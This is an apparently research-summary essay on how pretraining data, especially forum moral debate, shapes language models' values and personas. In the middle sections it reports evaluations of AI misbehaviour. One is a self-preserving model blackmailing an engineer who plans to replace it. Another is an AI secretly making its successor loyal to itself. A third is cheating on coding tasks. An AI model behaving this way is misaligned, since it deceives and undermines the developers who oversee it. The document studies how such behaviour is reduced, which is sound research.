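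The two sources also differ in subject. Feng and colleagues suggest that news reports cover economics more, while political talk on social media focuses on culture-war issues. Subject matter alone may therefore explain the result, rather than the way people argue online. A fairer test would compare news reports with Reddit discussions of the same events.

Another part of the study is a little closer to ethics, since deciding whether a remark is hateful is a kind of moral judgement. The team fine-tuned several versions of RoBERTa in the same way to detect hate speech. The version previously trained on left-leaning Reddit text scored higher than the right-leaning Reddit version on hate aimed at Black people (89.8 against 88.0) and lower on hate aimed at white people (85.1 against 86.9). These differences remained after fine-tuning on tens of thousands of labelled examples, but they are only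 about two points.

RoBERTa and GPT-2 both date from 2019 and are very small by current standards. Neither was trained as an assistant, so the opinions in this study are those of something like a base model. Feng and colleagues also list criticisms of the political compass test, including unclear scoring, a libertarian bias and vague statements. Forcing RoBERTa to choose an answer has the same drawback as asking a model for an AITA verdict, since a model's free answers can differ from its forced ones.

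Even a perfect political test would not fully measure a model's ethical dispositions. The statement about mothers concerns how people ought to live, but many of the others are about policy, which falls outside informal moral debate. People who disagree about tax can agree that the woman who lied about babysitting was in the wrong. A forum could move a model's politics without changing whom it blames for a broken promise. It could also change whom the model blames while leaving its politics the same, and the political compass test would not detect this.

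### Interventions on newer models

Two later experiments fix some of these problems, though neither uses moral debate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news that the Chinese government had scripted, other news from state-controlled outlets on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. They gave each version the same ordinary post-training in English before testing it.

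All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, and the scripted news had the largest effect. Waight and colleagues found that after training on only 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80 percent of the time when prompted in Chinese. The unscripted news covered the same events, so subject matter can't explain the difference between the two kinds of news. The experiment also shows that an opinion from pretraining text can survive post-training.

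The Llama 2 result probably overstates the effect a similar number of forum threads could have. Llama 2 was trained on relatively little Chinese, so a few thousand documents could easily make a difference. A training set with trillions of English tokens already contains a great many opinions about lying to one's family.

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, used real posts from Twitter. They continued training four models on roughly 1.2 million tokens of tweets, followed by a short round of instruction tuning, and then gave the models personality questionnaires. One experiment compared short, popular tweets with long tweets that nobody had liked or shared. Here are some of the scores, out of 100, for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

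| Trait | Original model | After long, ignored tweets | After short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

The popular tweets did more harm, but the jump in psychopathy after retraining on the ignored ones is just as striking. Either tweets of any kind have this effect, or the retraining itself damaged what Llama had learned in its original post-training. The second is quite likely, since earlier work has found that even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training. Retraining a version on text other than tweets would distinguish between these explanations. The study shows that the choice of social media text can affect how a model describes itself, but not how much of the change comes from social media text rather than from retraining itself.

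Model size may also affect how much of an opinion's effect survives instruction tuning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that the surviving share fell from about 40 percent in their smallest model to under 15 percent in larger ones.

### When toxic text makes a model easier to correct

All the studies discussed so far rest on the assumption that a model comes to resemble its training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a case where a change in the data moved the finished model in the opposite direction.

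They trained versions of OLMo 1B, a model with a billion weights, from scratch, and trained each on the same amount of C4, a filtered web corpus. They also added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, varying its share of the total from 0 to 25 percent in five-point steps. They trained each version twice to see how much the results varied by chance.

Next they tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was a prompt asking for respectful output. Two were SFT and DPO, as in ordinary post-training. The last was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity while it is writing. An automatic tool rated the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts (RTP):

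| Treatment | Toxigen, no 4chan | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RTP, no 4chan | RTP, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The base model pretrained on 4chan data was more toxic than the one pretrained without it, but it was less toxic after every detoxification treatment. The difference was small with SFT and large with DPO. Toxicity after treatment was lowest when 4chan made up around 10 to 15 percent of the pretraining data, and it rose again above that range.

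Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, raising average prediction loss from 2.62 to 3.23 for the 4chan model and from 2.60 to 2.88 for the clean model. Weak steering raised the 4chan model's loss only to 2.65 and still cut its Toxigen score by two thirds.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, so that moving along the direction makes the concept more or less prominent. A model has more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in, which means that some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

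entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length one, so the product is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. Suppose the directions for contempt and slang overlap by 0.8. Pushing the model 10 units away from contempt then also pushes it 8 units away from slang, and its writing becomes stiffer. With an overlap of 0.2, the same push moves it only 2 units away from slang.

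The proposal is that rare concepts get the worst directions, because training on very few examples of abuse doesn't push a model to keep abuse separate from other things. To test this, the team trained toy models to store 12 features in four dimensions. When one group of features was rare in the training data, those features were highly entangled. As the team added examples of them, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other features.

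The results from the larger models are consistent with this, though less clearly. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of individual parts of each model. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25 percent 4chan text. However, more of that model's classifiers were very accurate, and steering uses the parts with the most accurate classifiers. These results don't prove that disentanglement made DPO work better. Another possibility is that the model learned to associate abuse with 4chan-style threads, and produced less of it once DPO shifted its writing to a different style.

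The sign of an effect can change between the base model and the finished one. By analogy, a forum full of cruel verdicts might make a base model crueller but also give it a clearer concept of cruelty, and later training could then suppress the cruelty. Removing the forum might produce an assistant that is worse at noticing when it is being cruel. A study of the base model alone would then give the wrong sign for the forum's effect on the assistant.

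The reversal, however, depended on treatments that pushed against toxicity. Developers generally train against abuse, but few have a policy on questions such as whether a guest may skip a wedding to save money. Where later training pushes neither way, there is no reason to expect a reversal, and a leaning from the forum could persist. The experiment also used small models and measured rude output, not moral judgement. Li and colleagues leave to future work whether other traits behave the same way.

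### The missing experiment on forum debate

No published experiment seems to have added or removed informal moral debate in pretraining and then measured a model's ethical dispositions after post-training. Researchers have run such ablations on discussion of AI, but not on people's arguments about each other. Feng and colleagues used forum text, but they tested political leanings and stopped before post-training. Li and colleagues followed their models further through training but measured toxicity.

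*Small edits, large models* (2026) fine-tuned one model on Wikipedia text written by animal advocates and another on unrelated text. Perplexity on similar advocacy writing (lower means better prediction) fell from 11.9 to 8.4 after fine-tuning on the advocacy text, and was 12.4 after fine-tuning on the unrelated text. This shows that the model got better at predicting such text, but not that it came to care more about animals.

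A proper experiment would train several versions of a model from scratch, identical except for what happens to forum threads about people's conduct:

| Version | Treatment of the threads | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | They stay in the corpus | Baseline |
| No moral debate | Forum threads on other subjects replace them | The effect of moral argument, apart from forum style |
| Curated | Essays about the same conflicts replace them | Whether it matters who is arguing, and how |
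| One-sided | Only threads that condemn lying to escape a promise remain, repeated to fill the space | Whether the model follows the forum's verdicts |

The replacement text should match the original in length, quality score and number of repetitions, because a mismatch in any of these could also affect the results. Waight and colleagues' matching by topic and date is a good template for the curated version.

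Finding the threads would be the hardest part, because no existing category of web page corresponds to moral debate. Researchers would have to train a classifier on hand-labelled threads and run it over the whole corpus, including comments under news stories. Any threads it missed would make the forum's effect look smaller.

The natural share of forum text is also low. Forum pages about social life make up roughly 0.44 percent of an unfiltered web crawl, so a model trained on 20 billion tokens with that share would see only about 88 million tokens of them. The smallest share of 4chan data in Li and colleagues' experiment was more than ten times as large. Some versions should therefore contain several times the natural share, to test whether the effect grows with it.

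At that scale, the experiment is affordable. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 GPUs, so training all four versions three times would need at most about 2,300 GPU-hours. But a model with a billion weights can produce little of substance about a moral dilemma, and even OLMo 3 7B scored barely above chance on the ETHICS questions in the attribution study. A convincing experiment needs a model large enough to have dispositions worth measuring, which would cost far more to train. Training an existing model on more threads would be cheaper, but it wouldn't show what the model would have been like without the threads already in its training data.

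Every version would then need the same post-training, preferably repeated with a second recipe. With only one recipe, researchers might conclude that forum debate has no lasting effect when that recipe had erased it. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) compared post-training on coding data with post-training on general helpfulness data, starting from a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose midtraining was meant to instil compassion. On English questions about the treatment of animals, the coding version scored 32 percentage points higher than the helpfulness version.

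The tests should be run both before and after post-training, and they shouldn't look like AITA posts, because a model that had never seen the forum might do badly on its format without having different values. Russo and colleagues kept only 7.2 percent of their rewritten posts after filtering, which gives an idea of how much material such tests would require. The tests should also cover advice and action as well as verdicts, and concentrate on dilemmas on which AITA and the wider public disagree.

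If the base models differed but the assistants didn't, that would mean post-training had overridden the forum's influence, at least with those recipes. If the base models also gave the same answers, the most likely explanation would be that models learn the same lessons from novels, news and the rest of the web. If the assistant trained without forum debate were the harshest of the four, Li and colleagues' result would extend from abuse to moral judgement.

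## Moral text written for training, compared with forum text

There are no experiments on forum debate, but several teams have run similar ones with text they wrote to improve a model's conduct. Their results bear on whether a small amount of curated moral text can outweigh a much larger amount collected from the web.

### Philosophy as training data

Academic moral philosophy would be the natural text to compare with AITA, but there seem to be no published experiments that add it to a model's training data, or remove it, and then test how the model judges or acts.

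The closest experiment tested whether a model could imitate a philosopher. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes how researchers trained GPT-3 on the writings of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, and had it answer ten questions that Dennett had also answered. For each question, readers tried to pick out Dennett's answer from five answers, four of them written by the model. Experts on his work succeeded 51 percent of the time, and people with no background in philosophy did about as well as chance, which is 20 percent. GPT-3 had learned to write like Dennett, but the experiment didn't test whether the training changed its moral judgments.

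Other studies use moral theories as training targets without using philosophers' texts. *MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to push a small Qwen3 model towards utilitarian reasoning (judging by consequences), deontological reasoning (judging by duties) or virtue ethics (judging by character). Training towards the first two worked, even on dilemmas unlike those in training. Training towards virtue ethics had little effect, probably because the base model already favoured it, which the paper suggests may be due to patterns in the pretraining data. Forum talk is one possible source of such patterns, since calling someone an asshole is a judgement of character, but the study didn't trace the preference to its source.

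Well-written source material doesn't guarantee better judgement either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model on moral dilemmas from classic literature, with an automated judge rewarding the better argument. The model's verdicts became more decisive and depended less on the order of the options. But it got worse at interpreting fables and accepted a user's framing more often. Training on synthetic dilemmas produced most of the same change in style, so the reward seems to have mattered more than the literature.

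Because there is so little evidence on philosophy, the best substitute is research on synthetic documents, which are training data that a model writes in the style of ordinary web text.

### Documents about AI that behaves well

The largest such experiment is about how AI systems behave, not about everyday morality. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Only the text about AI differed on purpose:

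- The unfiltered model read whatever its web data contained about AI, including science fiction and warnings that AI might deceive people.
- For the filtered model, the team removed documents about AI, about 9 percent of the tokens, and repeated other documents to fill the gap.
- The third model read the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave, which made up about 1 percent of its training data.
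- The fourth read the unfiltered data plus the same amount of synthetic text in which AI systems behave well, often after considering the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbook chapters about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The team wrote none for the textbook questions, so that these could test whether the effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

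The figures are the percentages of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action. The last two columns show the article questions after post-training, first without a system prompt and then with one telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless:

| Training data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training | After post-training, with prompt |
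|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |

In the base models, removing about 50 billion tokens of found text lowered the misaligned share by 14 points on the article questions. Adding 5.5 billion tokens of curated text, with all of the found text still in place, lowered it by 36 points. Per token, the curated text had about 23 times the effect on the article questions and about 17 times on the textbook questions. These ratios are probably too high, because the filter was broad and much of the text it removed can't have been about AI misbehaving.

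Post-training consisted of SFT followed by DPO, using the same kinds of data as OLMo 3. It narrowed the gap between the unfiltered model and the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI from 36 points to 22. It also moved the model trained on documents about misbehaving AI from last place to second, much as post-training reversed the effect of 4chan text on toxicity. The change in rank depended on when the model saw those documents. When the team added them only in the last billion tokens before post-training, the base model chose the misaligned action 74 percent of the time, and the post-trained model still did so 46 percent of the time.

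The helpful documents also worked when they were added late. With only 500 million tokens of them at the end of training, the finished model scored 15 percent, compared with 13 percent for the model trained on eleven times as many tokens of them throughout. A developer can apparently get most of the benefit from a small, late addition.

These results may not apply to moral judgement in general. All four models were trained on nearly the same arguments about weddings and babysitting, so the experiment does not measure the effect of those arguments. The documents about well-behaved AI also had a narrow effect, barely changing the models' scores for traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. The base model did score lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that difference.

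The effect may be narrow because the documents were so similar to the test. Tice and colleagues also tried 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion, and 346 million tokens of stories based on a list of good principles. Neither set had nearly as much effect as the targeted documents. In the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one commenter guessed that much of the main result comes from the documents' similarity to the test. The textbook questions only partly address this concern, since the same model wrote them in the same format and on similar themes.

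The unfiltered model is also a weak baseline. Tice and colleagues gave the questions to the ordinary OLMo 3 7B, which had far more training but none of their documents, and it chose the misaligned action 15 percent of the time. Curated text may therefore be a faster way to produce behavior that longer conventional training would also produce.

### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, code and question answering. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the documents.

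On the original questions, the three versions came out in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the earlier study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. The versions trained on documents about good and bad AI differed clearly on only two of seven tests of chat behaviour. The version trained on good AI did better in a scenario that gives the model an incentive to blackmail someone, while the other did better on difficult trade-offs in areas such as health, education and law. The trade-offs test, which graded answers on concern for people's long-term well-being and freedom to choose, is probably the closest of the seven to ordinary ethics.

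Both versions scored at least as well as the third on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in the document behaved. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

This is not an exact replication. OpenAI added the documents only in midtraining, mixed in no ordinary text and used a different kind of post-training, so the weaker result could come from any of these or from the model's size. OpenAI also says 340 million tokens may have been too few. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about the original numbers, because a large change on questions that resemble the training documents can come with little or no change in how a model treats people.

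### A few examples against millions of tokens

In Model Spec Midtraining, a method that Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, a base model trains on synthetic documents about the conduct its developer wants and the reasons for it before it trains on example conversations. Developers hope the documents will determine which lesson the model takes from ambiguous examples. For instance, a model trained on conversations in which an assistant declines to write a false sick note might learn to value honesty, or only to avoid things that could get a user into trouble. The documents are meant to favour the first lesson.

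Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, confirmed that this can work but showed that it fails easily. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described AI dispatchers that followed a charter for sharing work fairly, and another described dispatchers that always chose the cheapest crew. They then trained models on 8,192 examples in which both rules gave the same answer. When the rules later conflicted, a model that had first been trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time.

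The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the cheapest crew won and the charter lost. The share of choices that followed the charter fell to 13 percent. These 164 were the only examples in which the two motives led to different choices, and all of them favoured the cheapest crew. When a tenth of the examples favoured the charter and another tenth favoured the cheapest crew, both motives weakened.

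In conversation, the changed model still recited the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, a familiar case of knowing a norm without acting on it.

The charter documents also had a limited effect on compliance with rules missing from the fine-tuning examples. Two of the seven rules appeared in the documents but never in those examples. Training on the documents raised compliance with these two rules from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one. The gains were smaller when the documents only described the two rules, without showing dispatchers applying them.

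Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) describes training Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic blog posts, emails and Reddit threads in which Gemini shows good character. The model could list the desired values before it reliably acted on them. The documents helped on most tests but took weeks to get right, and example conversations worked more reliably. The Reddit threads resemble forum text only in form, because a model wrote them to a plan and they contain descriptions of Gemini instead of arguments about people.

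The same project shows that a dataset can teach a model a pattern that no single example contains, even when each example is reasonable. The team included many conversations in which the assistant sensibly asked for clarification, and the trained model began asking for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

### Giving reasons as well as examples

Anthropic's work on Claude suggests that the quality of moral text can matter more than its quantity. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, Claude reads a company's emails and learns that the engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Across three kinds of scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

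The team tried several kinds of training conversation. In the first, Claude faced similar temptations and didn't give in. In the second, it also explained its ethical reasons. In the third, which the team called "difficult advice", a user faced a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and Claude helped them think it through.

| Training conversations | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards (%) |
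|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Claude resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15 |
| Claude resists and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3 |
| The same, with more conversations | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Claude advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding reasons helped much more. Training on the difficult advice matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader check for misaligned behaviour.

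The advice data are the closest of these texts to AITA, because a person describes a conflict and gets a reasoned judgement. They also show that text about a human's dilemma can change what an AI does in a dilemma of its own. But the answers were unlike typical forum replies. A model drafted each one, then rewrote it with the relevant part of Claude's constitution in view. Without the rewriting step, misbehaviour was 19 percent, barely lower than with no training. The drafts presumably gave some reasons too, so giving reasons doesn't seem to be enough.

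Reasons also help with the simpler task of predicting people's verdicts. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned a Mistral model on human moral judgements. The model predicted these judgements better when it first had to name the moral foundation involved, such as loyalty or care.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AI that behaves well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Fiction helped here, although it had failed in the experiment with Huck's AI companion. One difference is that many of Anthropic's stories explain the character's decisions. Anthropic says it is unsure what makes such stories work, and the two teams also used very different models and tests.

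The gains from the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but the charter's effect in the trading world did not last through later training. The reinforcement learning that followed the constitution documents targeted harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The two results are compatible if the effects of curated text last only when later training pushes in the same direction.

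### Documents or questions and answers

A forum thread shares features with both a document and a conversation, so it matters which format affects values more. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared the two using compassion for animals, a value that developers rarely train for. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on a few thousand synthetic reports and policy papers, and another on questions with compassionate answers. On a 26-question test of reasoning about animals, the first scored 77 percent and the second 40 percent.

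The comparison is badly unbalanced because the better model was trained on documents containing 5.12 million tokens about compassion, 27 times as many as the 0.19 million in the question-and-answer data. The same small Gemini model wrote the documents and graded the test, so the grades could favour a model that had learned its writing style. The result suggests that the document procedure as a whole worked better than the question-and-answer procedure, but it doesn't show that the difference in format was the reason.

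The advantage disappeared after about 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning. Those examples weren't hostile to animals, so a value can apparently fade even when nothing in later training contradicts it.

Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats more closely by turning each document into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant answers with the document's content. The documents taught facts about the constitution better than the chats did, but the difference was much smaller on open-ended questions, which are closer to conduct. If the same holds for other moral text, forum threads in pretraining would be a good way for a model to learn what people condemn, but would have no clear advantage for shaping what it does.

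### Moral language or plain facts

Forum replies are full of words like "cruel" and "selfish", and there is some evidence about how training on such words affects a model. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote short passages about animals, in pairs that differed in one feature of style. For example, one passage refers to a "moral duty" to free trapped animals from a ventilation shaft, and its partner refers to a "protocol" for freeing them. They trained base models on either 100 passages with a feature or 100 without it, then measured how strongly each model preferred a conclusion that favoured animals over one that didn't.

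Here are the differences each feature made to that preference. Before training, the score was 0.77 for Llama and 0.59 for Mistral:

| Feature of the text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certain instead of tentative claims | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Words of praise or criticism | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
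| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | not significant |

The title's advice to assert fits the moral vocabulary result better than the certainty result. In the certainty example, sensors have "conclusively confirmed" that an animal is present, which is a factual claim rather than a moral one. Several of the effects shrank in the larger model. Both models initially chose the pro-animal answer on 48 of 50 questions, so the experiment mostly measured whether the training preserved an existing leaning. In Llama, only three features raised the score above its starting value.

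Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, took nearly the opposite approach and avoided teaching values. They rewrote 934 cases from scientific papers about how people, and AI itself, depend on living systems. After training on these cases, Llama 3.3 70B made no harmful choices in 300 decisions about resources such as timber and water, compared with 70 before training. In a smaller model, training on a control text in the same style but without the ecology gave no improvement.

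The drop from 70 to 0 is limited evidence of a general effect, because the 300 decisions came from only five scenarios. When the same model had to choose from a fixed list under the greatest pressure, it still made the harmful choice in 64 percent of irreversible cases. The team trained each model only once. The training text was also partly persuasive, since it gave the AI a selfish reason to protect nature.

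These two studies can both be right. The first measured which of two given conclusions a model found more probable, and moral words may strengthen the link to a moral conclusion. The second measured choices with consequences, where knowing what a choice destroys is directly useful. Together they suggest that an argument's facts and its moral language, both of which are usually present in a forum thread, could each have an effect.

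### Moral comments from the start of pretraining

All the curated text so far came in separate documents or conversations. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead added short moral comments to ordinary web pages. They selected about 10 percent of the documents in a 500-billion-token sample of Dolma 3, and half of the selected text was harmful and half harmless. A model guided by a constitution inserted a first-person reflection at a random point in each document, responding to the text before it. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55 percent of the training text. The idea draws on Anthropic's theory that an assistant is a persona learned in pretraining.

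The experiment compared models with 3 billion weights that were trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, in both stages, or not at all. All the models then had the same fine-tuning. Those trained on the reflections from the start followed the constitution best. They also chose better on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, ranking truthfulness and justice highest, whereas the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. Adding the reflections only in midtraining didn't change the models' priorities in this way, but it did make them better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers.

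The experiments tested different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that late documents about AI worked nearly as well as early ones. A model may be able to learn late in training how an AI should act in a known kind of scenario, but need longer exposure to learn a general order of priorities. The benefit of starting early also grew with scale. On the risky dilemmas, it rose from about 4 points in a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points in the larger one.

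The benefits of the reflections depended partly on post-training. In the fine-tuning examples, the assistant reflected in the same voice, and the benefits shrank when the team used ordinary answers to the same prompts instead. Moral text in pretraining may therefore have little effect on an assistant until later training connects it to that text.

### What this suggests about forum debate

None of these experiments used real forum debate in pretraining, so what they imply about it is inference.

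The amount of forum text is probably not the main limit on its influence. The rough estimate of 0.44 percent for forum pages about social life is close to the 0.55 percent that changed the priorities of Minder and colleagues' models, although not all of the forum pages contain moral argument.

The larger difference is consistency. The reflections all express one constitution, and the documents about well-behaved AI all show good behaviour. AITA replies often disagree, so much of their effect on a model's verdict should cancel out. When replies nearly all agree, they should affect the model more as curated text does. This would fit the finding that models' verdicts are firmer on clear cases than on disputed ones, although other sources could produce the same pattern.

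Opposing replies may cancel out less in their reasons than in their verdicts. Readers who condemn the babysitter and readers who excuse her probably both think the lie needs an excuse, and both would change their minds if she had really been ill. A model could learn from both replies that promises and illness matter, without learning which side to take. If so, forum debate would influence which considerations a model raises in a dilemma more than which verdict it reaches. The experiments with Claude suggest that reasons can have a large effect, but hasty forum replies may be more like the unrevised drafts, which had almost none.

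A model could also learn from a divided forum how divided people are. Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, fine-tuned small models on moral dilemmas and anecdotes from AITA, along with people's judgements of them. The models' probabilities moved closer to the spread of human opinion, and Mistral 7B matched GPT-4o. This is direct evidence that forum cases can improve a model's knowledge of what people think, though it comes from fine-tuning and is weak evidence of how the model would act.

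The style of forum text does not clearly predict how strongly it will affect a model's stance. Replies tend to use moral vocabulary and blunt criticism, which strengthened a stance in the animal experiment, but the posts they answer are full of concrete detail, which slightly weakened it. Philosophy papers hedge more, but they also set out reasons at length. Baines and colleagues found evidence that a rule has more effect when the text shows someone applying it, and AITA has far more such cases than a philosophy journal.

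It is also unclear whether a philosopher's authority would affect what a model learns. A reply to the LessWrong post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* cites a 2025 study by Slocum and colleagues in which the reliability of a document's source had little or no effect on what models learned. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective.

On how AI systems should behave, a small amount of curated text can influence a model more than a much larger amount of text collected from the web, at least on tests close to what the curated text describes. A model's responses to everyday moral questions could be harder to change, because the web contains many opinions about lying to one's family but comparatively few about how an AI should design its successor, and none about the invented trading charter.

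## Personas: forum speakers and the assistant

Forum text could affect a model's ethics indirectly, by supplying some of the personas from which developers make an assistant. A persona is a character, with typical traits and values, that a model can simulate because its training text contains such speakers.

Anthropic set out its theory of personas, the persona selection model, in a February 2026 post by Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah, who credit earlier writers with the basic idea. According to the theory, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters and AI systems, much as an author can write a convincing liar without being dishonest. Post-training then refines one of these personas, called the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with.

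The theory also predicts what a training example will do. Ask what sort of person would give that answer, and expect the assistant to become more like that person. In its strictest form, post-training works like weighing evidence about who is speaking. Suppose three speakers might answer the woman who lied to get out of babysitting, and a developer trains the model on a warm, practical answer to a different quarrel. A speaker's new share is its old share times its chance of writing that answer, divided by the sum of these products for all three speakers. The numbers are invented:

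| Speaker | Share before | Chance of writing the answer | Share after | Chance of condemning the lie | Chance of condemning theft from a sister |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh forum regular | 50% | 1% | 9% | 95% | 99% |
| Forgiving forum regular | 30% | 4% | 21% | 10% | 98% |
| Patient counsellor | 20% | 20% | 70% | 60% | 99% |

The training answer doesn't mention lying, but the chance that the model condemns the babysitter's lie still falls from about 63 percent to 53 percent, because the harshest speaker has lost most of its share. The chance that it condemns the theft stays at about 99 percent. Anthropic considers this strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it shows how a model could pick up a moral leaning along with a tone of voice.

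The argument that forum debate matters through personas has four steps:

1. Models learn to simulate the speakers they read.
2. Forum debaters are among those speakers.
3. Post-training selects and refines an assistant from this repertoire.
4. The assistant keeps some of the debaters' norms.

Anthropic's own example of forum conversations supports the first two steps, but the claim about inherited norms goes further than its theory does.

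### Learning the speakers

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for when personas first appear, using 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, the model continued descriptions of a character with some trait, such as Alex, who means to cause harm, and of a character without it. The trait's persona vector is the model's average internal activity with the trait minus its average without it. If adding the vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, the vector has captured something real.

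Usable vectors first appeared within 0.22 percent of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Vectors from the base model also worked on the finished assistant, so post-training did not create these traits from scratch. But the team tested only four traits (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour), and a model could have a direction for rudeness without representing a whole speaker, such as a forum user who regularly judges strangers' behaviour.

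An older model, CTRL, gives more direct evidence about forum voices. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) labelled each stretch of its training text with its source, including 45 subreddits. Given the words "My neighbor is" and the label for relationships, the model continued with "a jerk and I don't know what to do". With the label for legal advice, it wrote that the neighbour was threatening to sue over a swimming pool. The Reddit data consisted of submissions, which are opening posts, so CTRL was trained on many requests for help from strangers and much less text judging them.

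For the people who reply, the best evidence comes from Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*. They sorted replies to people's problems into five types. The example replies here are invented:

| Type | Approach | Reply to the babysitter |
|---|---|---|
| Healer | Comforts, and helps the person choose | You're worn out. What could you tell her honestly? |
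| Stoic | Challenges constructively | You lied to her. Ring her and put it right |
| Technician | Gives neutral practical help | Here are three sitters who work on Saturdays |
| Enabler | Comforts, but avoids the problem | You deserve this. Don't give it another thought |
| Doomer | Attacks, and offers no way forward | You're selfish, and she'll never trust you again |

When the OLMo 3 7B base model answered 1,652 such problems, a separate model classed only 26.9 percent of its replies as Healer, so the base model could evidently produce the other types. But the type it produced rarely matched the one a human had chosen for the same problem. It reproduced some of the variety of human advice but was poor at fitting the type of advice to the problem.

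### Emergent misalignment

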